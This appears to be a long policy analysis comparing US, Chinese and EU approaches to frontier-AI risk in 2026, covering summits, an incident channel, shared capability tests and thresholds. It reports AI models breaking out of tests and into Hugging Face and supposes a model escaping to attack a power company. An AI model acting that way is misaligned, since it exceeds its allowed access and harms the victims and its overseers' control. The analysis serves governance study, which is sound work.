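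The warning takes up one sentence in a long essay. Qing lists it after deepfakes, AI-assisted attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, in a paragraph on why no country can control such risks alone. Much of the rest of the essay repeats familiar complaints about the gap between rich and poor countries and about "individual countries" that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. A sceptic could therefore say that Qing mentions human extinction mainly to strengthen the case for the kind of global governance China already wanted.

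But on 27 November Qiushi's website published an extract containing the warning under its own headline, so the journal's staff evidently thought the passage worth repeating.

The tone also seems to have changed since July, when the website ran Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?", 2026) after two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Zhong compared the models to a student who climbs out of an exam room and searches the teacher's desk for the answers. He treated loss of control as a real risk but also quoted the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears are exaggerated. He called the incident proof that the American approach puts too little emphasis on safety. In November, Qing wrote about frontier models in general and did not present the danger as an American problem or cite anyone who doubts it.

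Zhong says refusing to develop AI is definitely not the answer, and he criticises the EU for regulation that hampers innovation. According to jacquesthibs, the November essay doesn't call for slowing AI development either.

The less dramatic parts of Qing's essay may be more useful to a negotiator. Qing complains that countries have no basis for recognising each other's systems for grading AI risk, and that they use different thresholds for dealing with software vulnerabilities. He also lists joint risk assessment among the important areas of cooperation held up by mistrust between the major powers. A shared ceiling would need mutual recognition of grading systems, common thresholds and joint risk assessment, all of which are much easier to discuss than an acceptable probability of extinction.

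### The promised law and standards

On 3 November, about two weeks before the essay appeared, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The news site ifeng reported the announcement in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*.

The phrase "whole life cycle" could matter a great deal because, taken literally, it includes training and internal testing. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened at those stages, and the EU's authority over them is in doubt. However, the standards committee TC260 made a similar proposal in 2024 without saying which systems it would cover.

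It is also unclear which harms the legislation would cover. Yicai reported the same day on how the planning agency intends to respond to AI's effects on employment. An AI law could deal much more with jobs, data and industrial support than with biological weapons.

As of early December 2026, China appears to have neither a general AI law nor a binding standard for frontier models. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in effect since January 2026, include an article on AI that calls for better risk monitoring and safety supervision but sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. TC260's safety framework remains voluntary. Chinese developers therefore have no clear legal duty to withhold a model because it is too capable.

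The new standards would bind companies only if the authorities made them mandatory, and they would also need a way to distinguish frontier models from the rest. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence figure that Thorbecke cites, and only a handful are near the frontier. A compute or capability threshold would do this, and the choice of threshold would give other governments their first clear evidence of which models China considers dangerous.

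### Limits, or development first?

The November statement and the Qiushi essay could be early signs that China is moving towards limits on dangerous capabilities. Officials usually need political approval before they write costly rules, and language like Qing's makes it easier for regulators to propose them. Guidance has led to standards in China before, but the labelling rules that followed TC260's 2024 framework cost developers far less than shelving a model would.

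Chinese companies, however, have been free to release strong models whose weights anyone can download. In a September survey of the industry, Zhou Li (2026) describes three: Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 ranked fourth among 189 models in one independent comparison. In a passage on GLM-5.3, Zhou reports a score of 84.5 on part of CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in software, higher than the score of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

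The American government withdrew Mythos 5 and one other model in June. A single test doesn't show that the Chinese model matches Mythos 5 at hacking overall. But if it even comes close, China has let a company permanently give everyone an ability that the United States tried to keep from foreigners.

Chinese developers respond that open weights let cybersecurity teams inspect a model, modify it and use it for defence, according to The Straits Times. This argument is reasonable for hacking, because a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because people can't be protected against a new pathogen as quickly as software can be patched.

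Open weights also serve as industrial policy. The economist Alicia García Herrero, quoted by CEIAS, thinks China wants cheap open models to become the global default and weaken American companies' pricing power. She sees a commercial risk in this, because a company can't charge much for a model that anyone can run. Chinese developers with thin profits would find it harder to afford expensive safety work. But a rule that kept the most dangerous weights private would let them sell access to those models, so some might object to it less than expected.

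Chinese AI companies show little sign of slowing down voluntarily. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. The Qiushi essay warned about a similar process.

This evidence suggests that China still puts development first. Its warnings have become much more serious since July and shouldn't be dismissed as propaganda, but no Chinese developer has yet visibly given anything up because of them. The promised standards could change that if they required developers to keep private the weights of any model that passed a certain level of skill in hacking or biology. To reduce a risk, China would then be giving up some of the influence and market share it gains from open models. No Chinese rule seems to require this so far.

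## The United Nations debates and the Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and discussed AI each time. Both governments have said in writing that they will hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. They haven't agreed on a limit to the risk, and the EU had no part in any of the meetings.

### The panel, the Dialogue and the Security Council

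The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others discuss how to respond. Neither body can set a risk limit. The Assembly asked the panel for "non-prescriptive" reports, so the panel may estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but it isn't supposed to tell governments what likelihood to accept.

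The Security Council is more powerful because it can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them. At a Council briefing on AI on 23 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments to write shared rules (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed doing this in stages. Governments would start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

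The suggested ban would probably be easy to sign because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids countries from making these weapons by any method. For the same reason, it would add little unless it also restricted developers. A company could release a model that was very good at designing pathogens without using AI to make a weapon itself. The verification stage would be the main advance, but it would be much harder to negotiate.

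Clément Delangue, who runs the platform Hugging Face, thought the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that summer. When his team tried to use closed American models for defense, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model instead. Anyone designing a ceiling may face the same problem, since safeguards strict enough to stop attackers may also stop their victims from defending themselves. Roytburg adds that only well-funded companies could easily meet the testing and verification requirements that Anthropic and OpenAI want.

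Pakistan's foreign minister wanted to keep human judgment and control over AI, but warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of China's organisation, WAICO, and the warning closely matches China's complaint about chip controls.

### The slowdowns

Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced their own slowdowns that month. One Anthropic researcher had resigned in protest at what he considered reckless risks, and a senior safety researcher there had put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at 10%, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Amodei then announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development. Altman also scaled back OpenAI's development, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He told the Security Council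 that his company had slowed down before and would do so again.

Anthropic had already dropped its promise to keep its own risk acceptable whatever its rivals did, so its slowdown suggests that it had become more worried. But a slowdown is weaker than a ceiling, because it may only delay a dangerous model unless the company also says which test result would make it stop. Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, creating a "significant national security risk".

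At first, neither government welcomed the idea of deliberate restrictions. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China win the race. China's leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. A limit binding both countries equally might well provoke both accusations, but almost any proposal might do the same when the two governments distrust each other this much.

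### What the three governments said in September

On 22 September, the day before the briefing, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he posted that "super intelligence" would be a big topic with Xi, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). His administration has used "super intelligence" since that month as its term for AI, not for AI above human level.

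Prosecutors can punish a person who misuses a model or a company that breaks the law, but they usually act after the harm, which a ceiling is meant to prevent. They also can't do much to a model that has escaped.

Xi stood next to Trump at the White House a few hours later and said the two countries had the capability and responsibility to ensure that AI development "is always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted this as some openness to setting boundaries. Two days later, China's vice-president, Han Zheng, told the UN that countries should take a "people-centered approach" to AI. Neither man committed China to anything specific. Trump could also have endorsed human control without changing any American policy, because almost no one opposes it.

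The clearest European statement that month was the Commission's warning that it could recall models in extreme cases. Of the three, only the EU threatened AI companies with specific legal consequences, while the United States and China were mainly discussing how to communicate with each other.

### Beijing in May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at hacking. Lizzi Lee, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, writes that Chinese officials first suspected Mythos was hype or a pretext for restricting China's access. They later worried that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving its networks and infrastructure exposed. She thinks this worry gave China an incentive to support an agreement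 on misuse, cyberattacks and communication in a crisis.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led for the Americans on AI, said the two "AI superpowers" would start talking and set up a protocol on best practices to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) points out that this shifted attention from the two countries' rivalry to a threat they share. The ministers in Seoul had likewise limited their weapons clause to non-state actors in 2024.

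Pursuing this aim seriously would, however, require a large change in Chinese policy, because anyone, including a terrorist group, can download an open-weight model. Neither government seems to have said whether the protocol would cover such models.

Bessent also said that the United States could hold these talks only because "we are in the lead", and that keeping the lead was of the utmost importance. The first claim has some merit, since a country that is ahead can slow down more easily. But the two claims together make a ceiling hard to agree on, because the United States would accept a limit only if it kept its lead, and China would be unlikely to sign a limit designed to keep it behind.

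The lead may also be smaller than Bessent suggested. According to Fudan University, the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March on Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. Such a ranking is a poor guide to models' abilities in hacking or biology, which matter more here.

Very little of this was put in writing. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026) summarises the White House fact sheet and the Chinese foreign minister's briefing on the summit. Neither summary includes an outcome on AI, though both mention a new Board of Trade. On his way home, Trump said he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". On 19 May, in reply to questions, China's Foreign Ministry said the two presidents had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments. The previous dialogue had lapsed after a single meeting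 in Geneva in 2024.

By mid-September, the United States and China had still signed nothing on AI guardrails, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

### Washington in September

Talks resumed in New York the weekend before Xi's state visit, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng. The delegations were there mainly for trade, but China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that they also discussed AI. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI. That description overlooks the Geneva meeting, but it explains why both governments then referred to the "next" exchange.

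Xi told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, according to People's Daily Online's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). He also suggested that they guard together against the misuse of AI.

After the visit each government published its own text. The American one is a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese one came from the State Council. The passages on AI are short enough to compare line by line, in the wording that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes:

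| Subject | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The sides agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" in place of "SI" |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
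| Incidents | An agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI" in place of "SI" |

The two texts are so similar that officials presumably negotiated the wording together. The White House text describes the dialogue as already existing, while the Chinese text refers to an agreement to establish it. A meeting in October would have satisfied the White House text but not the Chinese one. These differences probably don't matter much.

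The difference between "SI" and "AI" could matter more. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". China's text doesn't use the term. Either China agreed to use it and then didn't, or it never agreed to use it in its own documents.

Neither text defines "SI". This is harmless for a dialogue, since everyone knows roughly what the officials will discuss, but the term could cause trouble in an agreement with obligations unless it were defined. If a later text required both countries to report "SI incidents", the administration's usage would cover any AI, including a faulty chatbot at a bank. A Chinese official could argue that the term ordinarily means AI above human level and report nothing, because no such system existed.

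Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) counts the dialogue and the channel together as one of the eight outcomes. The two armed forces also agreed, outside the eight, to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. An accident with a military AI system might fall under either channel, or both.

### What the incident channel could do

The channel's most obvious use would be to stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose a Chinese developer's model escaped during a test and broke into an American electricity company. American officials would see an intrusion from China and might reasonably suspect the Chinese armed forces. A prompt warning would give them a reason to wait and help the company find the intruder. But the warning could also be a cover story for a real attack, so the channel would work better between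 officials who already knew each other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel or what each side would tell the other. That was still unclear on 17 November. By then, Bessent had said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). But public statements didn't identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

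Sending a warning also means admitting a failure to a rival. A government that learned of an incident privately would be tempted to wait until it knew more, and by then the warning might be useless. Delaying would be harder if the two countries agreed on clear triggers for a warning, such as a model gaining access to outside computers without permission.

Agreeing on triggers would also be good practice for agreeing on a ceiling. Officials would have to decide which harms count and how large they must be, two of the choices a ceiling requires. The stakes would be lower, because a country that met a trigger would only have to send a message.

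Analysts gave the September result modest praise. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw an effort to make stability between the countries "more durable and institutionalized", quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thought that both sides wanted to avoid a catastrophe but that the value they place on AI for global competition made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

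In Amodei's plan, the alert system came last, after a ban and a way to verify it. The United States and China have started with it, most likely because it requires the least from them. That is a reasonable place to start, but it may not lead to the harder steps.

### Shenzhen in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described what he expected from the third meeting. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". The testing exchange went beyond anything in the September texts.

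Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips for China, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Looser chip controls had been one of Xi's main requests in September. He met Trump on 19 November anyway, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. This is some evidence that China doesn't require looser chip controls before it will talk about AI. It is much weaker evidence about what China would require before accepting a limit, because China gives up almost nothing by talking.

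Accounts of what the two presidents agreed come from several people and differ in how firm they are.

Trump said he and Xi agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), but Trump gave no details. BigGo Finance used the phrase "minimum guardrails" in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) and reported that the presidents discussed superintelligence without discussing a definition. Trump's language had clearly changed since September, when he wanted to leave AI where it was, but his view of regulation had changed less. He warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

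In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Xi had used nearly the same words at the White House. China didn't specify what it meant by the phrase, which could support strict rules on testing models that might escape or could mean only that a person should be able to switch a system off.

**Military decisions.** The most specific claim came from Bessent, in a television interview the day after the meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying, in one sentence, that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions". He later described a narrower rule, that neither country would launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

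The first version would cover a drone's decision to fire at a single vehicle, and the last probably wouldn't. It is also unclear what counts as human involvement. An officer who approves 400 targets in an hour, at nine seconds each, would satisfy a loose version of the rule but have little real control. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

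| Subject | Who described it | What is in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Trump | No public definition or list |
| Human control of AI | China | A phrase in its account, without a rule for applying it |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent | Nothing in the statements released after the talks |

The last entry relies on Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), which found no written statement containing the agreement. If Bessent described the agreement correctly, it covers far more than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But China could easily reinterpret a spoken American account, and Chinese officials may remember the conversation differently.

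Bessent also said in the interview that American companies needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. A Chinese reader might reasonably wonder how much cooperation he had in mind.

### Whether the dialogue met and the channel works

The talks due in November had not taken place by November 17, two days before the presidents met. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, and either government could call that the promised exchange, but a conversation between two leaders can't replace a meeting where specialists compare tests.

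There is no public sign that the incident channel is operating either. It could exist quietly, since governments don't always publicise such arrangements. But both governments were happy to announce the plan and could easily have claimed a working channel as a success, so the safest conclusion is that it is still only planned.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne, the issues left for that meeting include tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.

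### The EU outside the room

While the United States and China arranged to talk, the EU was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their summer incidents and discussing loss of control with the other G7 members. It is not part of the new dialogue or the incident channel. If a Chinese model under test broke into servers in Austria, the September texts wouldn't require China to warn the EU. The EU would have to rely on the developer's duty to report serious incidents, which might not apply if the developer sold nothing in Europe.

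The United States and China could also settle questions before the EU joins. In May, Bessent said the United States would put American best practices and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world". Fudan University suggests that the American approach to the dialogue could influence regulation elsewhere, including in the EU. If the United States and China agreed on a common test for hacking ability, the AI Office would be under pressure to accept it, even if European experts thought it too easy.

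Developers that sign the EU's Code, however, have to tell the AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable. In their dialogue, American and Chinese officials could exchange testing methods for years without having to explain this.

### The agreements measured against a ceiling

| Part of a ceiling | Beijing, May | Washington, September | Shenzhen, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | Misuse by non-state actors, according to Bessent | Undefined "risks" and "incidents" | Military action without a human, according to Bessent; otherwise undefined |
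| Level | None | None, and no threshold for an incident | Apparently zero for major military actions |
| Who measures | Nobody named | Apparently each government, for its own models | Nobody named |
| What follows | A dialogue | A message to the other government | Unspecified |

The military understanding is the only entry that specifies a level, but like the 2024 nuclear statement, it would restrict armed forces rather than the companies that build AI models.

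The most promising item concerning the models themselves is Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing them before release. Exchanging tests of hacking ability would be hard, because the American ones are classified. There is good reason for this, since a country that knows how its rival tests for dangerous hacking also learns something about how the rival hacks. Biology might be a better subject to start with. Both governments say they fear terrorists with biological weapons, and neither would obviously lose a military advantage by showing the other how it checks whether a model can guide a novice through a failed experiment. They could run the same test on their own models and compare the scores without first agreeing on which score is too high.

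## Where the three positions overlap

The United States, China and the EU largely agree on which harms to worry about, but no two of them have agreed on how much risk to accept. The table gives their positions in December 2026. "Law" means a binding rule in force. "Policy" covers official guidance, plans and voluntary schemes, including the EU's Code of Practice. "Speech" covers positions that officials have only stated.

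| Part of a ceiling | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | Hacking and CBRN weapons (policy); misuse by non-state actors (speech); deaths or damage above a set size (state law) | CBRN weapons, loss of control, threats to human survival (policy); loss of "human control" (speech) | Systemic risk (law); CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation (policy) |
| Level | None public | Five grades of risk, without probabilities (policy) | A duty to reduce risk (law); "acceptable" by criteria the developer writes (policy) |
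| Who measures | Developers (state law); CAISI and security agencies, if the developer agrees (policy) | Developers, third parties and regulators (policy) | Developers, and the AI Office if it chooses (law) |
| What follows | Export controls, case by case (law); early government access (policy) | Emergency controls (policy) | Restriction, withdrawal or recall (law); no release until the risk is acceptable (policy) |

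### One dangerous model in three systems

Suppose a company trains a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations, the threshold above which the laws of California and New York apply. Before release, the company asks 100 people with no training in biology to grow a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. Of the 50 who use the model, 20 succeed, compared with 5 of the 50 who work without it. A real attack would involve other steps, but the result suggests that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

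If the developer is American, no federal law requires it to tell anyone about a worrying test result. It might have a voluntary agreement with CAISI, the government's testing centre. The government's new review scheme might not apply, because the tests that Trump ordered in June measure hacking, and this model could be exceptional at biology and ordinary at hacking. California would eventually receive a summary of the company's assessments of the risks from internal use. A worrying result isn't in itself a critical safety incident, so it wouldn't start the 15-day deadline for reporting one.

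The company would judge the test result by its own published framework, which California law requires it to follow until it changes the framework. If the Commerce Secretary found out about the test, he could stop exports of the model, as he did with Anthropic's models, but a developer that could reliably check its customers' nationality might still sell the model to Americans.

If the company also sells in Europe, it has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The Commission would know about the model early, but it would not know about the virus. A company that has signed the Code must decide which of its own risk tiers the result falls into, add a safety margin, and hold the model back until it judges the risk acceptable. The AI Office would normally see the test results by the day the model goes on sale.

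After that, the EU has the strongest written powers of the three. Article 90 of the AI Act lets its scientific panel alert the AI Office to a suspected concrete risk. Article 92 lets the office request access to the model, including its source code, for testing. The Commission can demand safeguards under Article 93 only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The clause on restricting or recalling a model doesn't repeat that condition, though a company would surely argue that a recall needs at least as much evidence. Gathering that evidence could take weeks while the model remains on sale.

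A Chinese developer that wanted to offer the model as a public chatbot in China would need a security assessment and registration with the internet regulator, under 2023 rules that mainly concern political content. No Chinese rule clearly requires the developer to report the virus result. A developer that followed the official guidance on grading might put a specialist tool with few users in the middle of the scale. Chinese officials could probably stop the release informally, regardless of the rules, but only if they knew about the test.

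The developer could also publish the model's weights. Anyone in the United States or Europe could then download the model and remove its safeguards, however careful American and European developers had been with their own models. The EU's duties would apply if the developer offered the model in Europe, and the Commission could fine the developer and order it to withdraw the model, but existing copies would remain. The American review scheme excludes open models. None of the three systems would require a government to warn the other two.

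### Incident notification

A promise to report incidents would be the easiest of six possible agreements to sign. The United States and China have already agreed in writing to set up a channel for AI incidents. The Chinese version is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The EU isn't part of the channel, but it requires frontier developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

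The United States would first need a federal law requiring companies to report incidents. Without one, it could promise China a prompt warning and then learn about the incident from a company blog post, as the EU did in July. The main drawback of this agreement is that the governments would have to admit failures to a rival.

The three powers would need a common definition of an incident. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, think this could be a good subject for cooperation. The definition would have to cover the type and size of incident, what information to share and who should get it. The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), suggested that American officials start by briefing their Chinese counterparts on how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging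 Face, and take questions. That seems a good idea, since the most embarrassing details are already public. The think tank also recommended an "AI red phone", but conceded that red phones between the two countries have a mixed history.

Compliance would be fairly easy to check when an incident has a victim abroad. The victim will often notice the break-in, and its government can compare the date of the warning with the server logs. If a model escapes its test environment but never leaves the developer's network, no one abroad is likely to find out. It would make sense to start with incidents that cross a border and add the others later.

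### Human control of military decisions

Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi have now agreed that a human must be involved before either country launches a major military operation. He told CNBC that this had "nothing to do with competition", AsiaOne reported. The EU can't make a matching promise itself, because its members control their own armed forces and the AI Act exempts military AI. Each member would have to make the promise individually.

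*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that neither country's restraint in 2024 depended on the other's. Each thought restraint was a good idea anyway, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it. Such an agreement is stable because neither side gains by breaking it, but for the same reason it probably changed very little.

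A broader rule would require militaries to give up more. A warship under attack by 50 drones may have seconds to respond, and no navy will want to require an officer's approval for every shot. The governments would presumably exempt defensive systems and then disagree about which systems are defensive.

Checking compliance would be nearly impossible, because a software update could remove the requirement for human approval overnight and satellites couldn't detect the change. A Cold War precedent might help a little. In the early 1960s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and both countries were safer if both had them. One government could similarly publish a design for a lock that requires human approval.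 It couldn't verify that the other government had installed the lock, but it would benefit if the other did.

### A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons

The United States, China and every EU member state belong to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2025, Trump proposed an AI system to verify compliance with it. Amodei suggested a ban on using AI to make biological weapons as a first step towards shared rules. All three also have domestic measures. The United States wants suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders, Chinese guidance would keep sensitive weapons data out of training, and the EU's Code requires every signatory to assess the risk.

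A ban that only repeated the convention would require nothing new of governments, so a ban worth negotiating would also cover developers. It might, for example, require them to keep reliable safeguards on any model that gives novices serious help with a pathogen. They could then sell such a model with good filters and checks on users, but nobody could publish its weights.

China would have to restrict some of its open-weight developers. The United States would have to abandon its policy that open release is up to the developer. The EU would give up the least, though for this one harm it would have to replace each developer's own criteria with a common rule.

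MacCarthy and Schonander think it would be a mistake to use the talks to press China on open models, because China would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. They are probably right about general pressure on open models. China might be more receptive to a rule limited to biological weapons, because it would affect very few Chinese open models and apply equally to American ones.

Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so the United States could check Chinese compliance without asking permission. China would have more trouble checking closed American models. Anthropic included no Chinese institution in Project Glasswing, its scheme for sharing Mythos with organisations that defend software, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model. China could reasonably ask for a way to test American models before agreeing to a shared ceiling.

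### Shared tests for a few dangerous capabilities

Shared tests have more official support than one might expect. In November, Bessent wanted to exchange methods for testing models before release. China's 2025 Action Plan suggested that countries recognise each other's safety assessments. The EU requires developers to test their models with state-of-the-art methods. In May 2026, the G7 planned talks on making risk assessments easier to compare.

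Researchers in both countries have recommended something similar. A Chinese scholar quoted by aisafetychina, a newsletter on AI safety in China, calls a broad US–China framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow projects such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation. MacCarthy and Schonander would concentrate on hacking, weapons, and AI errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They also want both governments to send suitable delegates. By their account, the 2024 talks in Geneva drifted into politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

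Bucknall and colleagues are more cautious about testing. They consider four risks of cooperating with a rival: it could make everyone's AI more capable, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to sabotage something. Because of these risks, they judge that cooperation would be harder on joint evaluations and shared infrastructure than on verification research or agreeing on common procedures. This is an expert judgement based on specific reasons rather than measurements.

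One reason is that testers use techniques to draw out everything a model can do, and the same techniques can make a rival's model better. For example, telling models to "think step by step" was useful in testing and also improved their performance on many tasks. Another reason is that a good test of dangerous ability gives anyone who wants to build a dangerous model a score to aim for. In biology, a detailed test could also show where novices usually fail, and so roughly which problems a terrorist would have to solve.

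They suggest cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content. That would be safe but of little use for a risk ceiling.

A compromise would be to share the test procedure but keep the exercises secret. The three could agree on how many novices to recruit, how long to give them, what novices working without the model may use, and how hard testers must try to get the model to help. Each would write its own laboratory exercise. All three could then test the same open-weight model, such as Kimi K3. If American testers found that 20% of novices succeeded with it and Chinese testers found 45%, they would know that their exercises or methods differed, and could adjust them without exchanging the exercises.

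This would need mostly no outside checking, because a government that ran the test badly would get different scores from everyone else on the same model. Testing a rival's closed models is harder. The EU could help because it can demand access to any frontier model offered in its market, American or Chinese, while the United States and China have no comparable power over each other's companies. The EU would need a much larger testing team than it has now, and China might doubt its neutrality, given the EU's chip deal with the United States.

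### Common capability thresholds

With a shared test, governments could agree on a score that triggers a duty. For instance, they might prohibit anyone from publishing a model's weights if more than 25% of novices succeed with its help. The hypothetical model, at 40%, would exceed that limit.

The United States and the EU promised in Seoul to work on risk thresholds but never produced any. The EU's Code of Practice makes developers set their own risk tiers. In 2025, CSET thought the Code might shape what the world expects of frontier developers. China's latest official guidance includes studying which norms on catastrophic risk could win consensus, but the most specific Chinese red lines are unofficial. American officials have a threshold for hacking but keep it classified.

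Before the September talks, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers took as a list of China's conditions, according to the Center for American Progress. CCTV called for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and mere technological competition. It also asked the United States to prove that any rules would bind American companies equally, for example through published criteria and third-party audits. It mentioned "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

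The think tank argues that the United States has mostly met the condition about its own companies. It has restricted American models and left Chinese open ones alone, and a new Illinois law requires independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. This seems too generous, because the audits are a state requirement rather than a federal one, they don't start for more than a year, and the American criteria are still secret. But the gap is smaller than either government's rhetoric suggests, and the United States could publish a threshold for biology without revealing its hacking tests.

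The distinction between threat and competition is harder to draw, because American officials see Chinese access to advanced models as a threat in itself. A threshold based on what a novice can do with a model would avoid most of this argument, because a novice with a pathogen endangers both countries. Smaller disagreements would remain. Before the talks, the analyst Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

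The United States would have to bind itself to a published score and find a firmer legal basis than export control. China would need a mandatory standard, and its companies would have to keep some of their best models closed. European developers would no longer be able to set a looser tier, though the EU could still be stricter than the agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines and release restrictions until the United States and China had rebuilt some trust.

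Governments can check a threshold for released models by testing them. Unreleased models need some form of inspection. Bucknall and colleagues describe methods that could eventually allow it, such as hardware that proves how much computation a data centre has used, or audits whose results outsiders can verify. The main worry is that inspectors might learn other things, such as how the data centre protects itself. The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar problem by requiring surveillance flights to use certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Rivals might also hide a back door in the verification technology to fake compliance. Developing the technology in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw would reduce that risk.

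These methods were immature in 2025. Even a crude check on computing power could catch some violations, however. To train a model with 10^26 operations, a secret cluster that performs 10^18 operations per second, a hundredth of the size that Biden's order made owners report, would need

10^26 / 10^18 = 10^8 seconds

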